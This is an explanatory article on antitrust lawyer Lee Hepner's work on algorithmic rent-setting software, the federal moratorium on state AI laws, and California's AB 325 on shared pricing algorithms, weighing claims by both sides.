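# Lee Hepner on Competition-Based AI Regulation and the Fight over State AI Laws

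## Lee Hepner and San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software, 2024

Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and Senior Legal Counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), a think tank that opposes concentrated corporate power. Hepner has worked mostly on laws about the software that landlords, retailers and employers already use to decide what people pay or earn. Many other proposals for regulating artificial intelligence focus on the most capable models and the severe harm they might cause. Hepner's early work in this area includes a 2024 San Francisco ordinance on rent-setting software. Later work includes the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws and California's bills on surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to charge different people different prices for the same thing.

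The Capitol Forum's *Lee Hepner*, a speaker's biography, describes a civil litigator who represented plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, then spent a decade in and out of government working on corporate power at the local, state and federal level. An older biography, ProMarket's *Lee Hepner*, adds work with community and labor groups. It also lists an article in which Hepner and William J. McGee answered a call for more airline deregulation by arguing for a return to regulation. That position is typical of the anti-monopoly approach, which holds that government should limit concentrated corporate power with both antitrust law and rules set in advance. The American Economic Liberties Project states its own aims more broadly in *San Francisco Passes First-in-Nation Municipal Ban on Rent-Fixing Software* (2024), describing an economy in which firms of any size succeed on their merits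 and wealth is "broadly distributed to support equitable political power."

### Price fixing and parallel pricing

Antitrust law prohibits monopolization, mergers that lessen competition, and agreements that restrain trade. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits such agreements. Price fixing is an agreement among competitors on what to charge. Courts treat it as illegal in itself, so defendants cannot escape liability by showing that the price was reasonable.

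Parallel pricing without an agreement is generally lawful. Two landlords who read each other's listings and both raise rents to $2,200 break no law if each decides alone. Watching rivals is a normal part of competing, and a judge could hardly order a landlord to ignore a public advertisement. So a price-fixing suit usually depends on whether there was an agreement, and plaintiffs often have to prove one with circumstantial evidence.

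A hypothetical example shows how a landlord can gain from an agreement with competitors to raise rents. A building with 100 apartments renting at $2,000 a month takes in $190,000 a month at 95 percent occupancy. If the owner raises the rent to $2,200 and competing buildings raise theirs too, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so occupancy falls only to 90 percent and revenue rises to $198,000. If competitors undercut the new rent, occupancy falls to 80 percent and revenue to $176,000. The higher rent brings in more revenue only if the building loses no more than eight tenants. The owner therefore has reason to raise the rent only when competitors can be counted on to do the same.

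### RealPage's software

RealPage, of Richardson, Texas, is the largest US seller of revenue management software for apartment buildings. Its main products are AI Revenue Management (AIRM), the older YieldStar, and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how these products worked. The Justice Department filed it to explain a proposed antitrust settlement to the court and the public.

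By their account, AIRM and YieldStar drew confidential data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and responses, and projected occupancy from landlords' property management systems. RealPage trained models on such data from competing landlords. AIRM's models predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply and how likely a current one is to renew. When a landlord ran the program, it also drew on competitors' confidential data and produced a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each unit. The landlord then accepted or overrode the recommendation. LRO used the data the landlord entered, though this had at times included non-public data as well.

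The last step matters most to the claim of collusion, because a recommendation can't coordinate rents if landlords ignore it. The government alleged that RealPage pushed its customers to switch on automatic acceptance. According to the summary of the complaint in the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a landlord who wanted to reject an AIRM recommendation had to give a business reason, separately for every floor plan. The Justice Department also alleged that "guardrails" in the program overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings.

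RealPage disputes this account. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco seeks ban of software*, the company said landlords are free to reject its recommendations and denied advising them to hold vacant units off the market. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. In KQED's *SF Moves to Ban AI Housing Tools Linked to Price Fixing*, Hepner called the effect of landlords adopting a third party's recommendations "an old-fashioned price-fixing scheme."

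### The ordinance

Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced the ban on July 16, 2024. The board's announcement, *San Francisco Board President Aaron Peskin Introduces First-in-the-Nation Local Ban* (2024), quotes Hepner in support but doesn't say who drafted the ban. Hepner appears to have done more than endorse such laws. In a May 2025 interview for the podcast Organized Money, *The Wild World of Surveillance Pricing with Lee Hepner*, AELP's research director, Matt Stoller, asked him about the legislation against RealPage that he had "helped sort of create." The supervisors gave the ordinance final approval by a vote of 11–0 on September 3, 2024, and it took effect on October 14.

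San Francisco's current law, *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited*, forbids anyone to sell or license an "algorithmic device" to the city's landlords for setting residential rents or occupancy levels, and forbids landlords to use one. An algorithmic device is revenue management software that performs calculations on non-public competitor data about local or statewide rents or occupancy to advise a landlord on what rent a unit can fetch or whether to leave it vacant. Non-public competitor data includes actual rents, occupancy rates and lease dates, even if anonymized.

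Software that runs only on public data falls outside the definition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors said so in the findings of its *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2024) and added that the ordinance does not regulate how much rent a landlord may charge. The ordinance also exempts reports that publish existing rents in aggregate without recommending future ones, and tools that set rents under affordable housing programs.

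The ordinance removes the hardest part of an antitrust case, which is showing that landlords agreed with one another, as the Sherman Act requires. A tenant instead has to show that the landlord used the software. The City Attorney may sue both sellers and landlords, while tenants may sue only landlords. Civil penalties run up to $1,000 per violation, and each apartment counts separately in each month, so a year's use on the 100-apartment building above could cost $1.2 million before any damages. A tenant who wins also recovers legal fees. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2025), which took effect that October, gave nonprofit groups whose primary mission is protecting San Francisco tenants the same right to sue as tenants. This could matter because few tenants know what software set their rent.

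The share of the city's housing that the ban affected is less certain than the campaign for it suggested. The 2024 findings put it at up to 70 percent of all rental housing. Peskin's announcement traces that number to the tenants' class action, where it covers only multifamily units and includes every vendor's software. RealPage said in Bisnow's *San Francisco Bans 'Price-Fixing' Software For Apartments* that its own software served 10 percent of the city's rental market. The two figures measure different things and could both be right. Hepner estimated to KQED that "tens of thousands of units" belonged to companies that use the technology.

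Hepner presented the ban as a complement to building more housing, saying in the American Economic Liberties Project release that it would help ensure "that greater housing supply converts to lower prices for renters." On Organized Money, Hepner described a chart from the class action in which rents fell as vacancies rose before about 2015, but both rose together after the pricing tools became widespread. The higher-rent, emptier building in the example would produce this pattern. However, the chart is the plaintiffs' exhibit, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in those markets.

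RealPage called the ordinance "misplaced" and blamed a severe shortage of rental units. Local figures give the company some support. Bisnow reported that San Francisco's vacancy rate fell to 6.4 percent in the second quarter of 2024, the lowest since early 2020. That casts some doubt on the idea that landlords were keeping more and more apartments empty.

RealPage also said that its software "can be configured to comply with the new ordinance." If so, landlords could turn off the confidential data and keep setting rents with a shared program. Hepner addressed that possibility on Organized Money, explaining that lawyers focus on secret data because an independent business has no reason to give its figures to a rival unless the two are conspiring. But even without secret data, Hepner considers it collusion, perhaps "a soft form" of it, when a vendor supplies many competitors with an algorithm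 that uses the same data and does the same job, intending them to set prices with it.

Hepner cited *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court decision, and the need for "independent centers of decision making." The phrase comes from a later case, *Copperweld* (1984), but the facts of *Interstate Circuit* do help his argument. A theater chain had sent the same proposal to several film distributors, each of whom knew that the others had received it. The distributors went along, and the Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had ever spoken to one another. Whether landlords resemble those distributors depends on what they knew and wanted. Landlords who buy a popular program without caring who else has it are more like neighbors who happen to use the same accountant. Hepner's test concerns the vendor's intent, but plaintiffs suing under the Sherman Act would still have to show that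 the landlords joined in.

### The $3.8 billion estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden estimated that coordinated pricing through RealPage's software cost US renters $3.8 billion in 2023. That is about $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, for each apartment priced with the software, which implies about 4.5 million such apartments.

Economists at the White House Council of Economic Advisers inferred the software's effect on rents from elasticities, which measure how sharply demand drops when prices rise, rather than from observed rents with and without the software. Their *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from a study by Calder-Wang and Kim. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 percent, but if every building in the market does so, demand falls by only 1.93 percent. The elasticity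 for a group of landlords using the same program is between these two, depending on the group's share of the market.

If a quarter of a city's apartments use one program, the group's elasticity is about 4.08. In the standard model, a seller's profit margin as a fraction of the price is one divided by the elasticity, so a rent of $2,000 implies a cost of about $1,509. Landlords with that cost who priced independently, each facing a higher elasticity of 4.79, would charge about $1,907. Coordination therefore adds $93, or 4.6 percent of the $2,000 rent. The council ran this calculation for each metropolitan area, treating users of LRO as a separate group from users of AIRM and YieldStar.

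The estimate is best read as the size of the harm if the collusion theory is right. The method's weak point is its starting assumption that observed rents are coordinated, so it would return a positive cost even if landlords had ignored every recommendation. The council based that assumption on Calder-Wang and Kim, whose statistical test found coordination among landlords with the same software. The council also concedes in the appendix that if landlords would have coordinated anyway, the software did not cause the cost. The estimate leaves out any savings from more responsive pricing. It also leaves out the likely rise in rents at buildings that do not use the software, which is why the council called its figure a lower bound. RealPage said in Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025) that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions."

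### The lawsuits

Tenants began suing in late 2022, after a ProPublica investigation. Their class actions eventually named RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators as defendants. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords the following January. The department settled with RealPage on November 24, 2025.

Under the terms, the software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and no longer comes from an active lease. Limits on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical, each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance, and a monitor oversees compliance for three years. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The company said the terms "bless the legality of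 RealPage's prior and planned product changes," according to Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025).

Hepner called it a "sham settlement" and told the same outlet, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement* similarly questioned whether RealPage could continue to serve as an "algorithmic cartel manager." Hepner's objection applies equally to the San Francisco ordinance they had praised, which also does not restrict the use of public data, although it makes no exception for older confidential data. California lawmakers returned to the subject in 2025 with AB 325, a law on common pricing algorithms.

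The Justice Department kept the terms of its settlement with RealPage after eight public comments, and a federal judge approved them in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The states, which had not joined the settlement, told the court that it did not resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Some states have also settled with landlords. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million in a deal announced the week before the federal settlement with RealPage. LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount, and a judge approved that deal in June 2026 (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

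The largest sum came from the tenants' class action, in which a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 15 filing cited in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The class covers people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund is less than a tenth of the White House estimate for 2023 alone, but it is a poor guide to the harm because parties settle for less than the full claim when either side might lose.

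The White House figure cannot show whether San Francisco's ban has lowered rents, because it is an estimate for the whole country in the year before the ban. A direct test would compare buildings that gave up the software in October 2024 with similar buildings in cities that had no ban. The results would still be hard to interpret, because buildings outside San Francisco were losing much of the same feature. RealPage began letting customers everywhere remove non-public data in 2024, and the federal settlement then restricted the use of that data nationwide.

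## The federal attempt to stop state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, seven months after San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software took effect, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a moratorium that would stop states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Hepner and AELP opposed the moratorium from the day a committee approved it. The Senate dropped it that July. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have since looked for other ways to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a bill to do so.

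### The text of the moratorium

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states outright from regulating a subject, which is called express preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025) classify the moratorium as express preemption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

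The version that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, Section 43201 of *HR 1*, would have barred states and their political subdivisions, such as cities, from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. It covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce." It defined an automated decision system as any "computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics ..." whose output, such as a score or a recommendation, serves to "materially influence or replace human decision making." This definition extends well beyond chatbots to include credit scores and programs that recommend rents.

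The first of two exceptions covered laws that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove obstacles to AI or streamline procedures such as permitting. It could not place substantive requirements on AI unless they came from federal law or from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Any fee had to be reasonable and cost-based. The second exception covered provisions that carried criminal penalties.

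The drafters joined the three conditions with "and." Read literally, the text would exempt a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to promote AI, which is true of hardly any consumer protection or antitrust law. Frazier and Thierer, who favored the moratorium, treated the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. Their reading makes better sense of the clause about general laws, but it conflicts with the literal wording.

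### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*. Before the floor vote, the text gained language about interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, and an exception for criminal penalties, which Tech Policy Press' *US House passes 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* traced to the House Rules Committee. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

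Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate rather than the 60 votes it takes to end a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike provisions from such a bill if they have little to do with the budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium was tied to spending in the same section, which gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes him calling the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that purpose. The link is weak, because the department can buy software even if a city like San Francisco forbids landlords to use certain programs.

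Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to tie the measure more firmly to the budget. The committee's June 5 text required states to pause their AI rules to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. It also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, as Haykel (2025) pointed out in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*. Cruz revised the text after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, but the Center for American Progress argued that the condition probably still applied to the whole $42.5 billion program, not only the $500 million that the bill added. San Francisco might then have lost its ordinance because California wanted broadband money for its rural counties. The parliamentarian eventually accepted a rewritten provision, according to Built In's *What Trump’s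 ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*.

Some Republicans still objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which bars people from copying a musician's voice without permission. On June 30, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, reported a compromise between Blackburn and Cruz. The compromise would cut the pause to five years and list laws on child safety and on a person's voice and likeness as examples of generally applicable laws. But it would protect these laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

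That condition probably defeated the purpose of the list. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, observed that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate. They also expected that companies could sue to block enforcement without waiting for the federal government to act. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new wording as clarifying an exemption that already covered civil rights law, product recalls and much else.

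More than 130 organizations working on child safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation disagreed, in a statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. They had different reasons to worry about AI, but the text was broad enough that they all opposed it. Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that it would stop state rules such as New York's proposed RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, along with laws on hiring software and facial recognition. People concerned about rents and people concerned about catastrophic risks therefore both stood to lose state laws.

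Blackburn soon turned against the compromise. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was less unanimous than the count makes it look. Even Cruz voted to strike once the deal had collapsed, and several Republicans later supported other versions of the idea.

### Hepner's statement of May 14, 2025

On the morning of the committee vote, Hepner called the bill "a sweeping and reckless attempt" to shield powerful companies "from any sort of accountability" in a statement in the American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025). He named "Big Tech monopolies," RealPage and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group. These otherwise dissimilar companies all use software to help make decisions about other people, which is roughly what the bill's definition of an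 automated decision system covered.

Hepner then listed what states would lose, including laws protecting workers from "abusive quotas and surveillance." The claim that the bill would preempt these laws is well founded where a law singles out software. Haykel judged that the moratorium would likely void an Illinois law that bars employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and requires them to tell employees when they use it. A limit on warehouse quotas that applies whether a manager or a program sets the quota would have had a better chance of surviving.

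Hepner's warning that states could not consider laws protecting children from "online predators and addictive algorithms" is only partly supported. Haykel thought the definitions might reach social media algorithms, so a state law restricting addictive feeds was at real risk. But the moratorium would not have affected a law against adults who solicit children, because such a law doesn't regulate AI. The same is true of ordinary fraud statutes, although Hepner included fraud among the harms to which the bill would "open the floodgates."

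The moratorium's effect on insurance laws is harder to judge. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, bars health insurers from letting an algorithm decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary and requires a doctor or other licensed professional to make that decision. This limits an automated decision system, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects state insurance laws from federal laws that don't specifically concern insurance. California could have argued that the moratorium left SB 1120 in force because it never mentioned insurance. Insurers would surely have argued the opposite, and patients would have had to wait for the courts to decide.

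Hepner's last claim was that the bill would give companies "a new weapon to deter any discussion" of harms that are still poorly understood. The House text barred states only from enforcing AI laws, so they could still debate and pass them. Still, few legislators will spend a session on a law that can't take effect for a decade, and companies could use the private lawsuits that Arnold and Bullock expected as a threat. The history of other technologies supports Hepner's point about poorly understood harms. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, compared the moratorium to deciding, a few years after the invention of electricity, which level of government should license electricians and regulate power lines.

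### Whether the moratorium would have shielded RealPage

Hepner added that the bill "would shield RealPage and others" even as the Justice Department was supporting efforts against algorithmic price fixing. The claim holds up well for San Francisco's ordinance. The city is a political subdivision of California, and its ordinance limits both the sale and the use of RealPage's software. The software is an automated decision system because it uses statistical models to recommend rents, and it has entered interstate commerce because a company in Texas sells it to landlords in California.

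None of the moratorium's exceptions would have protected the ordinance. The ordinance restricts pricing software rather than promoting it, and its penalties are civil, not criminal. The moratorium also counted ordinary data analytics as an automated decision system, so it would have protected nearly all revenue management software. That would have weakened any argument by the city that its law is generally applicable because it covers such software with or without AI. It is also hard to say that the ordinance treats comparable methods alike, because it does not forbid a human consultant to collect confidential rents by telephone and advise the same landlords.

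The Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law, is a general statute that prohibits price fixing by any method and long predates pricing software. A court could well have decided that it doesn't "regulate" automated decision systems and so needs no exception. Frazier and Thierer noted that courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. The Cartwright Act also carries criminal penalties, so the exception in the House-passed bill gave it further protection, though not necessarily in civil suits. That exception did not exist when Hepner spoke, and the Senate committee later removed it.

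The uncertainty would have been greater for laws in between, such as AB 325, California's later law on common pricing algorithms, which put rules about software inside the Cartwright Act. Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the only safe statement about the phrase "generally applicable" is that it excludes laws that single out AI, and found no court decisions that settle the rest. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems," rather than for AI alone. But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium protected, so a law drafted on this advice might have been preempted too.

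The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their own laws, but federal law would have stayed in force. The Justice Department could have continued its case against RealPage, and tenants could have continued to sue under the Sherman Act. Hepner was right that the bill threatened the new laws on pricing software, but his claim that it would end accountability of "any sort" was wrong. Losing those laws would still have mattered to tenants, because a case under the ordinance is much easier to prove than one under the Sherman Act.

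### The argument about a patchwork of state laws

Supporters of the moratorium had a serious argument, mostly about companies that build AI and sell it nationwide. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, the great majority of them in the states. If New York and Illinois each adopted its own reporting rules and audits for AI developers, a small company would have to satisfy both, and perhaps later a third state's. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, argued in committee that large companies could afford to comply with differing state laws while small ones could not. This should trouble anyone who takes the anti-monopoly approach, because a fixed cost of compliance can protect the largest firms from competition.

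Supporters also pointed to Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce and to past uses of that power. In 1978, the Airline Deregulation Act barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. In the 1990s, Congress limited state taxes on internet access. Frazier and Thierer credited that restraint with the success of the American internet industry. The airline example is unlikely to persuade Hepner, who has argued for regulating airlines again.

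Bullock replies that the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on business, because most bills fail and most of those that pass require little of developers. The 1978 act was also much narrower than the moratorium. It left states free to regulate pilots' licenses, airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, whereas the moratorium covered nearly every law aimed at AI and offered no federal rules in return. Bullock does agree with the moratorium's supporters that developing the most capable models is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government should ideally regulate, and that hasty state rules could do lasting damage.

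That concession applies less to the laws Hepner works on. Renting an apartment in San Francisco is highly local commerce, even if the software comes from Texas. The cost of complying with different local rules also looks modest, because RealPage said its product could be configured to satisfy San Francisco's. A stronger objection would be that dozens of cities might each define the forbidden software differently. Congress could solve that problem with a national rule on pricing software, but the moratorium did not include one.

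### Trade agreements

AELP saw the moratorium as one part of a longer campaign. In its May 2025 release, outside Hepner's statement, AELP said its Rethink Trade program had identified nearly 50 state policies on AI and children's online safety that the technology industry was also trying to preempt through international trade agreements.

Such agreements can limit regulation because governments promise one another not to adopt certain rules. For example, the agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 restricts governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it, with an exception for specific investigations. A state requirement for routine inspections of pricing software could conflict with that restriction. The effect is weaker than the moratorium's, though, because under the US statute implementing the agreement, only the federal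 government can ask a court to invalidate a state law for violating it. The figure of nearly 50 also includes proposals that no state had passed, so it counts the policies AELP thought the industry opposed, not laws about to be invalidated.

### The executive order and Colorado

Republicans tried again in November 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new preemption language. They tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but failed. Bullock thinks supporters who want an ordinary statute will have to offer some federal AI policy in return, because they need Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

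President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order assigned the court challenges to the Justice Department, which Hepner had cited as an ally against algorithmic price fixing. The department had settled its case against RealPage 17 days before the order.

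The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) responded through Pat Garofalo, its director of state and local policy, rather than through Hepner. In *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), Garofalo said that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws" and called this one an attempt to "intimidate and blackmail states through litigation and funding threats." Garofalo is right about the law. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue and can sometimes attach conditions to grants, but only the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorized can preempt a state law. The government's lawyers would have to convince a judge that a state law violates one of these.

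Colorado shows that a lawsuit can influence a state AI law without a ruling. The state's 2024 AI Act, the most ambitious state law of its kind, set duties for companies whose systems help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. While the suits were pending, the legislature rewrote the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

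The federal suits may have influenced Colorado, as Garofalo had feared, but the state's governor, Polis, had his own objections to its law. Frazier and Thierer had listed Polis, a Democrat, among the supporters of a moratorium in 2025, months before the executive order. Other states were less easily discouraged, and six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

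### Where preemption stands in December 2026

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Implied preemption means that a court finds that federal law displaces a conflicting state law even though Congress did not expressly say so. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only describe the commission's view, which judges could reject.

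Congress has moved toward narrower bills. In March the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard." According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years. Congress was still far from agreement in September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

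Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, as well as rules for businesses that use AI. San Francisco's ordinance would probably survive because it governs landlords' use of pricing software, and its limits on sellers fall outside the three areas. The state laws now most at risk are those for developers of the most capable models, such as California's SB 53.

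Even those may now be safer. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption," Broadband Breakfast reported. Under that approach, federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any rule that protects people more. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which supporters of the moratorium had set out to prevent.

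## California's pricing laws and Hepner's Senate testimony, 2025 to 2026

On July 1, 2025, the day the US Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, a California Senate committee took up AB 325, a bill about software that competitors share to set prices. The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) was one of its three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 6. Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, which covers only rental housing, AB 325 covers every industry. In AELP's *Economic Liberties Applauds California's New Statewide Ban on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025), Hepner said shared pricing software provides "cartel production services."

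Hepner has also worked on bills against surveillance pricing, but those have fared much worse. Hepner testified about surveillance pricing to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026.

### What AB 325 forbids

AB 325 added two prohibitions to the Cartwright Act, both about a "common pricing algorithm." The definition in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* covers any method that two or more firms use to influence a price or a commercial term, such as output, using competitor data. The data can be public or confidential, and prices include wages. The definition does not cover a program that one company builds and uses only itself.

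The first prohibition bars anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The second bars anyone from using or distributing one and coercing another firm to adopt the price it recommends, even if competitors have no agreement.

The law doesn't define coercion, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025) took it to mean imposing negative consequences on a firm that refuses the price, such as a financial penalty or a lower place in search results. Hepner had online platforms in mind. One example discussed on Organized Money was Amazon, where merchants might have a better chance of appearing in the "buy box," the featured offer, if they used Amazon's pricing tool. Hepner said investigators and courts were still examining the practice. A judge would have to decide when rewarding merchants who use a tool amounts to punishing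 those who refuse.

AB 325 also made it easier for an antitrust complaint to survive a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs usually have to get past that motion before they can see the defendant's internal documents, where evidence of an agreement is likely to be. In federal court, the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* requires them to allege parallel pricing plus facts that point to an agreement, such as a company acting against its own interest. Under AB 325, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action." The change applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not the claim involves software.

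### How the bill narrowed

An early version of the bill, which LegiPlex (2025) reproduces, banned pricing algorithms that used competitors' nonpublic data, much as San Francisco had. By May 2025 the bill was far broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Cartwright Act* (2025), it would have made it illegal for a company to set prices with a program that it should have known another company used for similar products. The plaintiff would not have had to show a conspiracy or coercion.

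That draft closely matched the "soft form" of collusion that Hepner described on Organized Money the same month. Under the draft, two landlords who bought the same popular program could have been liable even if the program used only public listings and neither landlord cared what the other used.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition would cover separately designed programs, because nearly all pricing software learns from similar data. That was a fair criticism of the draft. The June version added language on coercion but still covered users who should have known they were taking part in a price-fixing scheme. The September version dropped that clause and limited the definition to a method that firms share. The law reflects Hepner's wider theory mainly in its coverage of public data.

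A companion law, SB 763, raised the penalties. Newsom signed it on October 8, according to the law firm Pillsbury. According to Paul Weiss, another law firm, the maximum criminal fine for a corporation rose from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. An earlier draft had proposed $100 million. The maximum fine for an individual rose from $250,000 to $1 million. Prosecutors can now also seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Private plaintiffs could already recover three times their damages.

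### Whether AB 325 changed the law

The law firm Sheppard Mullin doubted that AB 325 would have much practical effect. Its *California Passes Broad Limits On "Common Pricing Algorithms"* (2025) suggested that the law may cover nothing that the Cartwright Act didn't already cover, because a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion. The state attorney general's office, which supported the bill, conceded part of this, writing that "price fixing is illegal under existing law," according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).

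Sheppard Mullin's objection is right about the first prohibition, which restates existing law, but only partly right about coercion. In *Kolling v. Dow Jones* (1982), a California court had already found that a supplier who coerces its distributors can form an unlawful combination with them, but under AB 325 the plaintiff no longer has to prove the combination. The third change, to the pleading standard for complaints, is probably the largest. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) linked it to two lawsuits against casino-hotels that federal judges had dismissed.

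Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City had sued over pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. The Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case on July 29, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

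The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn its current, non-public rates and occupancy, and that the software combined these with competitors' data to recommend room rates. The hotels accepted about 90 percent of the recommendations. They were supposed to override a recommendation only in "need and extreme circumstances," and each was scored on how often it did so. Rates rose together even as occupancy fell. The trial judge had stressed that the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years and kept the final say over prices. The Third Circuit held that the allegations still supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to fix rates.

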